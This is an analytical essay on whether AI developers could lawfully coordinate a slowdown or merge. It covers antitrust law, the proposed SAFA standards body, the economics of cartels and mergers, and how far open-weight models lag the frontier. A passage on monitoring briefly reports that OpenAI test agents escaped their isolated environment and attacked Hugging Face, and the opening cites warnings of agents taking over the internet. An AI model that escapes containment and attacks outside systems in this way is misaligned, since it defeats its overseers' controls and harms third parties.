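Amodei then published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on 12 September. He warned that swarms of AI agents acting outside human control could take over the internet in as little as six months. He wanted the industry to slow down and proposed a three-part plan. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first part, promising outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. The plan also called for developers to coordinate on their pace.

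Amodei recognised that this might be illegal. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, he wanted the American government to mediate the discussions "or at least enable" them. The government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" but would not have to take part.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed the essay, Musk and Hassabis on the day it appeared. President Trump called talk of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity a hoax. Chinese state media disliked the safety pact because it was partly a plan to keep China behind. Amodei had said he wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead. Tom's Hardware reports that *China Daily* called the plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

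On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private American organisation that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers. Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to go ahead without government oversight. They had provisionally named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

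According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, SAFA's planned duties are to write rules for reporting accidents and security breaches, decide what qualifications an independent auditor needs, and support outside organisations that test models before release. It would also spell out what developers must do to keep the safety promises they have already made. Its founders had not agreed on whether it should test models itself. None of these duties includes telling a developer to stop or slow down, so SAFA would be a much weaker pact than the one Amodei had proposed.

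SAFA would also be weaker than FINRA, which American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join and which a government agency supervises. AI developers could stay out of SAFA. The three companies had wanted a government role, and the White House had considered one. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relays The Information's account that officials drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to reach a consensus within the industry first.

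That condition gives the opponents close to a veto. Zuckerberg thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Meta trains frontier models, and Nvidia sells chips to anyone the law allows, so if both refuse to join a pact, at least one strong competitor remains outside it and can still buy chips. 李 reports that SAFA's first evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open-weight models. But SAFA would decide which models count as frontier models. Some people in the industry feared that its standards would become a barrier to newcomers, and the Canadian developer Cohere accused the companies of forming a "cartel".

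In September the three companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A separate agreement with the White House has begun to address some of the same issues. On 3 December officials met representatives of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX, Meta and Nvidia, which had signed a voluntary accord on AI. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The accord includes the two members that SAFA lacks, apparently because each company is to monitor its own models rather than coordinate with the others.

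### Could developers legally agree to slow down?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts have long read this as covering only unreasonable restraints. They condemn some agreements almost automatically, including those between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason". The person suing must show that the agreement harms competition, the companies can reply that it also benefits competition, and the court considers whether they could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way.

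An agreement to share a method for detecting dangerous behaviour in a model would probably pass this test easily, since it improves everyone's product and doesn't require anyone to produce less. Agreeing on a common safety test would be riskier, especially if outsiders could not afford it. An agreement not to train larger models for six months looks like a limit on production. An analysis on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, similarly concludes that a company can slow its own work for safety, but that agreements between competitors on release dates, training investment or the pace of innovation raise much greater concerns.

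The developers would argue that they were protecting the public. The Supreme Court rejected a version of that argument in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's rules stopped engineers from competing on price, on the grounds that price competition would tempt them to cut corners and produce unsafe buildings. The Court held that a defence under the Sherman Act cannot rest on the claim that competition itself is harmful.

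The safety case for a pact rests on much the same claim, that developers rush because they compete and so should agree to compete less. Even if the argument is right, it could fail in court. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) suggested that the 1978 decision may prevent judges from weighing safety against lost competition.

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a test case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in a federal court in California on 18 September. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow down, and so reducing the value of what subscribers pay for. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country. CBS News quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which closely follows the 1978 decision.

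The subscribers may find proving the facts harder than arguing the law. Several executives publicly praised an essay, but that doesn't mean they agreed to carry out its proposal. Each company may also slow down for its own reasons. The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something, but the industry released a stream of new models in October and November and hardly seems to be holding back.

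SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and take its part to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let it split off (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, published 16 November). The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the companies had made an illegal agreement.

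In the same month, four nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for the opposite reason. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that the groups want a California judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models. If the groups somehow won, the companies would all have to stop because of a court order, not an agreement among themselves, so the Sherman Act would not be an obstacle.

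### The argument over an exemption

Congress could exempt the developers from antitrust law, but the officials who enforce it have shown little interest in an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the developers might use safety rules to keep new competitors out. His predecessor, Lina Khan, said that existing laws covered dangerous products and that AI was not exempt from them.

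Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He offered to meet any frontier lab with a concrete concern, and pointed to a 2014 statement by the two agencies that companies could normally share technical information about cyberattacks. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that genuine safety work needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". He also denied that AI companies need to coordinate to make safe products.

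Altman partly agreed with Amodei. He welcomed federal safety requirements in his reply to Amodei's essay, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Yet according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. That is much broader than Amodei's "narrow waiver". In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse.

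The two sides were partly talking about different things. Kanter and Woodward are probably right that developers can already share safety research and warnings. But that doesn't help with a collective slowdown, the part of Amodei's plan that most needs legal protection. Most of the Chamber's experts also opposed an exemption, though many would welcome guidance. A company can, for instance, describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. A favourable answer would offer some reassurance, but a state or a private plaintiff could still sue.

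It would be safer for the developers to ask Congress to impose the same pause on everyone, because American law generally lets competitors lobby together for regulation, even regulation that would reduce competition. The government would then control the terms, and it could include Meta whether or not Zuckerberg agreed.

### Would the law allow a merger?

Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. The government does not have to prove that prices have risen or quality has fallen. It can go to court before the deal closes, and companies planning a large merger must notify the government in advance.

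A rough calculation suggests that American agencies would presume a merger of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to be harmful. The agencies measure concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. Under their 2023 guidelines, they presume that a merger is harmful if it raises this score by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. If the market had five equal competitors, the score would be 5 × 20², or 2,000. A merger of three of them would raise it by 2,400, to 60² + 20² + 20², or 4,400.

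The companies would answer that the market has more than five competitors. If it also includes Chinese developers and makers of open-weight models, and there are ten equal competitors, the score after the merger is 1,600, which is below that threshold. But to win this argument, the companies would have to show that customers could easily switch to another supplier, in which case the merged company could not shut anyone out for long. The government would find it easiest to challenge a merger that could exclude the rest of the world.

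Undoing a merger is harder than blocking it. In 2020 the FTC sued Meta, partly over its earlier purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. By the time Judge James Boasberg decided the case in November 2025, TikTok and YouTube had become strong competitors, and he ruled that Meta had no monopoly. *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) describes a wider worry that technology moves faster than antitrust cases. AI changes faster than social media did, so the government's best chance to stop AI developers from merging would be before the deal closed.

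A financial crash could lead courts to allow a merger they would otherwise block. Courts may let a company buy a failing competitor if bankruptcy could not save it and no other available buyer would threaten competition less. The companies have to prove all this, and they rarely succeed. But a developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments it could not cancel would have a better case than most, partly because few buyers outside the industry could afford to rescue it.

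## Would a merger or a pact hold together?

Even if the law allowed developers to combine, each would have to expect to do better inside the combination than outside. That is hard to arrange because companies that hold back usually help competitors that don't.

### The merger paradox

*Losses From Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983) shows that companies can lower their combined profits by merging. The paper uses Cournot's model of competition, in which several identical companies make the same product at the same constant cost per unit. Each company decides how much to produce, taking the others' output as given, and the price falls steadily as total output rises.

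Suppose there are five companies, and the margin on each unit (price minus cost) is 60 minus the total number of units. Each company then does best to make 10 units. The total is 50, the margin is 10 and each company earns 100.

Now three of them merge. If the other two kept making 10 units each, the merged company would cut its output from 30 to 20, which would raise the margin to 20 and its profit from 300 to 400. But the higher price leads the outsiders to produce more, and the merged company then does best to cut back further. Each of the three remaining companies ends up making 15 units, at a margin of 15. The merged company earns 225, 75 less than its parts earned separately, while each outsider's profit rises from 100 to 225.

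With n companies, each earns an amount proportional to 1/(n + 1)². After m of them merge, n − m + 1 companies remain, so the merger pays only if

(n + 1)² > m(n − m + 2)²

With five companies, the left side is 36. The right side is 50 if two merge, 48 if three do, 36 if four do and 20 if all five do.

| Companies that merge | Their joint profit before | Their joint profit after | Each outsider's profit after (100 before) |
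|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 144 | 144 |
| 3 | 300 | 225 | 225 |
| 4 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 5 | 500 | 900 | no outsiders |

If four of five companies merge, their combined profit stays the same, while the fifth company earns four times as much as before. In *Losses from Merger* (1980), the working paper that preceded the article, Salant, Switzer and Reynolds calculated that a merger of fewer than 80% of the companies always reduces their combined profit in this model. The required share is lowest in an industry of five. If the thirteen or so frontier developers were equals, at least eleven would have to merge to increase their combined profit.

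Unlike these companies, AI developers spend heavily on training before they sell anything. Suppose each of the five companies spends 60 of its 100 on training and keeps 40. Three separate developers would then keep 120 between them. If they merge and train one model instead of three, they pay the 60 once and keep 165 of their 225, so merging now leaves them better off. Salant and colleagues allow for savings of this kind, but point out that the savings may be too small to cover the loss from merging.

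The merged developer could instead pool its compute to make a better or cheaper product. If each unit costs 40 to make, leaving training costs aside, and sold for 50 before the merger, a merger of three breaks even if it lowers the cost of a unit by about 8%, or if customers will pay about 6% more for the better product. Pooling compute could plausibly achieve that.

Stopping outsiders from gaining too is much harder. In the example with training costs, the three owners share 165, or 55 each, while each outsider earns 165. Every developer would therefore like the others to merge without it. If the merged developer offers a better model, the outsiders gain less, but in this example they still earn more than before the merger unless customers will pay at least 40% above the old price for that model. The merged developer would drive the outsiders from the market only if its model were worth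 more than twice the old price to customers.

Cournot's model doesn't fit every market. If companies set prices and sell somewhat different products, outsiders usually respond to a merger by raising their own prices, and even a small merger can be profitable. AI developers set prices, but they also order chips and data centres years in advance. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) mentions a theoretical result that companies that commit to capacity and then compete on price can end up with the same prices as in Cournot's model.

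Those advance orders might also help a merged developer. If it has to pay for its chips whether it uses them or not, outsiders may expect it to keep output high and see less reason to expand. Salant and colleagues acknowledge that a merged company never loses if it can take its rivals' reactions into account in this way. But a developer that keeps selling as much as before does not reduce anyone's access to AI.

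### When members have reason to keep a pact

Economists usually use three quantities to study the temptation to defect from a pact. C is a member's profit per period if everyone cooperates. D is its profit from defecting, which it collects for one period before the others find out. N is its profit per period after the pact collapses and everyone competes openly.

How much the future matters depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a dollar of profit one period from now. A member that always cooperates gets C/(1 − δ) in today's money. A defector gets D once and N in every later period, worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

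δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

If three equal companies sell the same product and compete on price, open competition pushes their profits to zero. Under the pact, each gets a third of the monopoly profit, but a company that slightly undercuts the others gets nearly all of it for one period. With the monopoly profit set at 1, the threshold is (1 − 1/3)/(1 − 0), or 2/3.

This threshold isn't very demanding. A company that values a dollar next year at 80 cents today would keep to the pact as long as the others could catch it cheating within about 22 months. A pact with more members is harder to sustain because each gets a smaller share for cooperating. With five members, the threshold rises to 4/5.

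A developer that secretly breaks a pact on the pace of AI might hope for much more than the one good period an ordinary defector can hope for, especially if it thinks its AI could improve itself faster than anyone could respond. If a secret defection has a chance p of winning the whole market for good, and otherwise leads to open competition as before, the threshold becomes (2/3)/(1 − p). It is 0.74 if p is 10%, and 0.95 if p is 30%.

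Once p passes 1/3, no degree of patience is enough to hold the pact together. A perfectly patient company ignores the first period and compares a certain third of the market with a chance p of all of it. Patience normally holds pacts together, but here it also raises the value of what a defector could win. A pact of five equal members would break if a defector had a one-in-five chance of winning everything.

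Fear of a catastrophe can make the pact hold. Suppose p is 40%, so that the pact would otherwise fail, but the defector's rushed model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that ends everyone's business. A developer that cares only about its own profits still defects, because the threshold is slightly above 1. But if it thinks the disaster would be three times as bad as owning the whole market would be good, the threshold falls to 0.71, close to the original 2/3.

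Whether the pact holds depends on what members believe about the risk and about each other. With the same numbers, a perfectly patient developer still defects if it puts the chance of disaster below about 2%, so one member with such a low estimate can break the pact. If a developer thinks two rivals are secretly racing, holding back protects it much less, because the disaster may happen anyway.

The usual threat against defectors is also weaker in a pact about safety. Members of an ordinary cartel can threaten to return to open competition, which costs them money. In a safety pact, the same threat would mean resuming a race that the members think might kill them, so they might prefer to stay careful even after catching a defector. A developer that expected this would have less to fear from being caught.

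Mark Zuckerberg thinks that developers have enough reason to be careful without a pact. He argued that a developer would face large legal claims if its models caused harm, and that any laboratory neglecting alignment "will fall behind" (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). In the formula's terms, he thinks D is lower than it looks. As an example, he said Meta had delayed its Muse agent to strengthen its security without first asking other developers to do the same. But delaying a product to make it more secure is much easier than holding back a model that might win the whole market.

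### How long do cartels last?

The best evidence on real pacts comes from cartels, in which competitors agree to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. Levenstein and Suslow brought together nine samples, the largest with 1,348 American cases. The average cartel lasted between 3.7 and 10 years, depending on the sample. They also added case studies of 19 industries, which cover 50 separate periods of cooperation with a median length of six years.

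How long cartels last varies widely around these averages. A cartel in aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, lasted only from January to November 1990 because a major producer refused to help raise prices. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before its first breakdown. Many cartels fail within a year, but those that survive the early period often last five or ten years.

These figures probably overstate how well cartels work. Attempts that failed at the start leave few records, and some cartels existed on paper for years but had little effect on prices. On the other hand, some of the samples consist of cartels that prosecutors caught, and the most successful ones may have stayed hidden.

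New competitors were the most common cause of collapse in the case studies, ending just over a third of the periods of cooperation. Bargaining problems, such as disputes over market shares, ended about a quarter. War ended 15% and legal action a little over 10%. Cheating ended only three of the 50 periods. It seems to play a larger role in four international samples, where "cheating and disagreement" caused 24% to 59% of collapses, but that category also includes open quarrels.

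Cheating may have ended few cartels because the successful ones worked hard to prevent it. In seven of the 19 industries, members sold through a joint agency, so no company could secretly cut its own prices. European makers of cartonboard, a packaging material, sent their order and production figures to a Swiss company, Fides, which sent back the totals. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, a company that sold more than its quota had to buy from a member that had sold less.

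In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2011) found that cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand changed were much less likely to break up. Cartels that punished suspected cheats were more likely to break up, perhaps because punishment causes resentment, or perhaps because only cartels already in trouble need it. Either way, the evidence gives little support to the idea that threats of retaliation are enough to keep members loyal.

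The same article found that changes in how heavily individual companies discounted the future affected how long cartels lasted, but market interest rates did not. That is worrying for a pact among AI developers, because they may not stay equally patient. 虎嗅网 notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to go public, and that investors' demands for growth could make it more expensive to slow down. A developer short of cash might care much more about next year's sales than about keeping to the pact.

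Companies can also learn to cooperate. After about a decade of mostly unsuccessful negotiations, Swedish brewers formed a cartel in 1894 with better ways of checking on members. Their next one, formed in 1906, lasted fifty years. AI developers might also need several attempts, but they may not get another chance if a safety pact fails at the wrong moment.

How long a pact has to last depends on its purpose. If developers want a few months to understand a dangerous model, even a short-lived cartel would be enough. Keeping advanced AI from the rest of the world would take much longer, and high prices would keep attracting new competitors. Some cartels have turned to governments to keep newcomers out. Citric acid makers, for example, obtained protection from cheap imports. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicts that the regulation Amodei wants would protect large developers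 from smaller ones. If so, it would reduce the threat from new competitors, one of the most common causes of cartel collapse.

### Could developers form an "AI OPEC"?

A few days after Amodei's essay on pacing, Hoffman (2026) argued in the Semafor column *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* that tech executives are too competitive to form a cartel, and that Zuckerberg certainly wants no part in one. Zuckerberg's refusal is strong evidence, because he controls one of the developers that a pact would need. The point about executives' competitiveness is weaker, because American railway companies competed fiercely in the nineteenth century and still repeatedly formed cartels, though most didn't last.

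OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, has existed since 1960, far longer than a typical cartel. Levenstein and Suslow left it out of their survey because governments have aims besides profit, such as influence abroad, and can enforce agreements in ways that companies can't. Saudi Arabia, a member, can also cut its own production to support the price, or raise production to punish members that produce too much. In the mid-1980s, it grew tired of cutting while others exceeded their quotas, so it raised production and the price collapsed. Members have often exceeded their quotas since then, and some have left, including Qatar in 2019 and Angola in 2024.

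AI developers would find it harder to withhold their product than oil producers do, because oil left in the ground can still be sold later, while a withheld model loses value as competitors improve theirs. No developer has an obvious equivalent of Saudi Arabia's spare capacity, although Google, with its own chips and large advertising income, may come closest. OPEC has also never shut anyone out of the oil business. Its high prices have helped pay for drilling elsewhere, much as outsiders in the merger model profit from other companies' restraint.

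Developers would also find it harder than oil exporters do to check on one another. Analysts can follow tankers and estimate how much oil a country exports. They can also see data centres in satellite images and estimate how much electricity they use, but they can't tell what the chips are doing. According to Thomas, Zuckerberg said Meta had committed the "significant majority" of its compute to products for users and not to self-improving AI. Competitors can't confirm this from outside, or tell what Meta does with the rest.

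Watching for new releases doesn't help much either, because developers use their best models internally first. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing them, and hundreds attacked the website Hugging Face. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model. A rival relying on OpenAI's public releases would not have known what that model could do.

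Progress is also harder to measure than prices. According to *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026), the second step of Amodei's plan includes limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress. If a member's next model is surprisingly good, the member may have secretly trained it with more compute than the pact allows, or its researchers may have had a good idea. Cartels have a similar problem when sales fall and members can't tell whether someone is undercutting them or customers are buying less. In some theories, this uncertainty alone can set off price wars.

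The best answer is to put inspectors inside the companies. The outside evaluators in Amodei's plan could do roughly what Fides did for the cartonboard makers, and more, because they could see the work itself. If they could spot a forbidden training run within weeks, they would shorten the period in which a defector benefits and reduce p, since the defector would have less time to get too far ahead for the others to catch up.

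But every member would have to trust the inspectors. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired Accenture, a consulting company, as an evaluator and is paying it $1 billion over five years. Rivals may not want to rely on an inspector that earns so much from one of the companies it inspects. They may also worry that inspectors who work in several laboratories will carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally.

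A merger or an inspectorate would also be hard to start. According to 虎嗅网, Altman told his staff that OpenAI must not fall behind because either arrangement would need companies or governments to coordinate on a large scale, and OpenAI could not give up its advantage while it waited for them to agree.

This doesn't show that OpenAI would break a pact. A company can sensibly refuse to slow down alone and still keep its word once its rivals slow down too. But if every developer reasons this way, they will all keep racing until the pact begins. The leader at that point will want terms that preserve its lead, and the others will want time to catch up. Bargaining problems like this have ended far more cartels than cheating has.

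### Does a full merger solve the problem?

A full merger seems to remove most of these difficulties. If OpenAI and Anthropic had the same owners, neither team could make those owners richer by secretly taking customers from the other. The managers could see every training run without outside inspectors. The success of joint sales agencies also suggests that cartels last longer when members give up some of their independence.

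Companies have sometimes merged because their cartels failed. Levenstein and Suslow cite the Canadian oil industry, where competitors consolidated after failing to sustain a cartel, and mention a similar explanation for the American trusts of the late nineteenth century. A failed pact between AI developers could therefore lead to a merger, if the authorities allowed one.

Google's merger of its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, has held together since April 2023, even though the two had often worked separately and competed for resources. The combined laboratory makes the Gemini models, which are among the best in the world. But Google had owned both for years, so it didn't have to persuade two sets of shareholders or decide which chief executive would lose control of a company.

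Rivals that merged would have to agree on who leads. OpenAI might not accept a project led by Google, or Google one led by OpenAI. 虎嗅网 points out that when competition ends, the struggle for power moves from the market into the institution. Teams inside the merged developer would still compete for chips and for the right to decide what to train and when to release it, but they could no longer settle the argument by releasing a product and seeing who bought it.

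People who lost such an argument could leave, as many have before. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and started xAI in 2023. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta.

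Disagreement about safety contributed to some of these departures. Anthropic's founders wanted a company that put more emphasis on safety, and Sutskever named his company after it. Concern about safety may therefore not be enough to hold a merger together. People who care a great deal about safety often disagree about how to achieve it, and the losing side may conclude that starting another company is the safest option.

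Legal control of an AI developer can be of little use without its staff. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. If Amodei had accepted the board's merger proposal that week, the merged company might have owned OpenAI's models and contracts but lost nearly everyone who knew how to improve them.

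SpaceX's purchase of xAI is a more recent but less clear test. In *Antitrust Policy Hangs in the Balance as Respected Top Prosecutor Departs*, Weber and Renbarger (2026) describe an "executive exodus" after the merger, in which two of xAI's founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, left. Other founders had left before the deal, so the merger may not have been the cause. xAI is still one of the leading developers, which suggests that a company with enough money and chips can survive losing important people.

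How departures affect a merger depends largely on where people go. They can take their knowledge, but not the model weights or the data centres, so anyone who starts a new company has to raise a lot of money before it can compete. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab each raised billions of dollars, yet neither had clearly joined the leading group by late 2026. Anthropic did join it, but it started when training a frontier model cost far less.

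Joining an established outsider is much easier. Courts in California, where many of the leading American developers are based, generally refuse to enforce contracts that stop employees from working for a competitor. In 2025 Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google merged, many of their researchers might be unhappy about it, and Meta could try to recruit them.

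The savings that make a merger profitable could make this worse. Three developers have three teams designing their next models, each with its own leaders. If they merge and train one model, they need only one such team, and the people passed over know nearly as much about building frontier models as those kept on. The merged developer could pay them to stay, perhaps with shares they would lose by leaving, but then it would save less. Any company outside the merger with plenty of chips could still offer them more.

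## How quickly do outsiders catch up with the leading models?

A merged developer that kept its best people would still have to stay ahead of the companies outside it. Competitors have usually matched recent leading models within about four to seven months, though the figure depends on the developers compared and the tests used.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the best open-weight model was an average of four months behind the best model of any kind from 1 January to 28 May 2026. Epoch AI measured the lag for each day as the time since the best model of any kind last scored no higher than the best open-weight model available that day. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was an average of three months.

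Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counts an older leader as "no better" than an open-weight model if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test is generous to open-weight models, and if they must have the higher score outright, the average lag is six months. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0), released the previous August, but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released on 18 November. On the stricter test, Kimi K2.6 was therefore about five months behind when it came out, and the lag grew by a day every day until someone released a better open-weight model.

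Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures something narrower, the ability to carry out cyberattacks. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. AISI also tested models on simulated company networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model that Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

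Newer estimates are at the upper end of that range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, includes an October 2026 estimate for cyberattacks and a September one for a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built furniture. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports another, by Lyptus Research, based on 291 tasks.

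| Who is behind, and at what | When | Lag behind the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, many benchmarks (Epoch AI) | 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open-weight models, many benchmarks (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Open-weight models, cyberattacks (Lyptus Research) | 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Open-weight models, cyberattacks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
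| Open-weight models, furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Open-weight models, cyberattacks (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese models, many benchmarks (Epoch AI) | since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |

The last row comes from a comparison of countries by Epoch AI, which found that every model to lead its index since 2023 was American.

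AISI warns against applying its result to other abilities. It also says the result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model when it came out, but was significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

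Still, a model that is half a year behind can do a lot. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich. They add that hardly anyone had used DeepSeek's celebrated R1, from January 2025, for economically valuable work.

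### The leaders also overtake each other

In Epoch AI's table of scores, first place passed from OpenAI to xAI in July 2025, back to OpenAI in August, to Google in November, to OpenAI in December, to Google in February 2026 and to OpenAI again in March. No company kept first place for longer than 15 weeks in that period, and Google's second turn lasted two weeks. Many of the margins were tiny, so some of these changes may not be real. For example, xAI's Grok 4 led by less than 0.2 points, while a single score is uncertain by several points. But several companies were clearly close to level.

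A merger of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have to compete with open-weight developers, most of which are short of compute, and also with Meta and SpaceXAI, which are not. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored 155.1, just below the best models from early February, so it lagged by about two months.

### What the measured lags leave out

Developers can train a model to do well on public benchmarks without making it much better at anything else. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compares results on the two kinds of benchmark and concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that is right, Epoch AI's estimate of four months could become seven or eight. But the post also mentions that private tests may overstate the gap, because the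 people who run them often use outside companies to host the open-weight models, and some of those companies may run the models badly.

The estimated lag also depends on the choice of benchmarks. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it reported that the model beat OpenAI's week-old GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks. The independent blogger scaling01 noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that the 35 included no serious tests of mathematics and no tests of cybersecurity. On one popular index that heavily weights short programming jobs, Kimi K3 was less than two months behind. On Epoch AI's broader index, scaling01 estimated a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

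That figure measures the time since American developers reached Kimi K3's level, not how long China will take to match today's best American models. To estimate that catch-up time, scaling01 extended the trends of the two fastest-improving Chinese developers and projected that they would match Claude Mythos Preview around the end of December 2026, almost nine months after Anthropic announced it. The range is wide, from late October to April 2027. In late November, Kimi K3 was still the highest-ranked Chinese model on the voting site Arena, which suggests that China wasn't closing the gap quickly.

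Leaders can also be further ahead than outsiders know. Anthropic's staff began using a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. If merged developers used their best model only for their own research, outsiders couldn't compare its scores with those of their own models, and the measured lag might shrink even as the leaders pulled further ahead.

A score also doesn't show how many copies of a model its owner can run. A country whose model matches the leader's, but which has a tenth of the chips, can run only about a tenth as many copies to design weapons or build the next model. A single customer, however, can often afford to use a follower's model more than the leader's, because open-weight models tend to be cheap. AISI found that, on tasks both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task at advertised prices, while Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

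### How capability spreads

The followers perform this well with far less compute than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The followers must be benefiting from the leaders' work or using their own chips much more efficiently.

**Published research** is the oldest way for outsiders to catch up. Google described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT. The leading companies now publish much less about how they train their models, but secrecy has delayed followers less than one might expect. Google DeepMind at first said little about how AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins, yet a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months.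 OpenAI disclosed few details about o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of one programming benchmark, finds that DeepSeek released a capable open-weight reasoning model four months after OpenAI's preview of o1. Open-weight developers had needed more than a year to match GPT-4.

Once researchers know that something works, they can stop wasting time on ideas that don't. Even if the merged developers published nothing, every product they sold would show outsiders that something works. The merged developers would also keep learning from whatever outsiders published.

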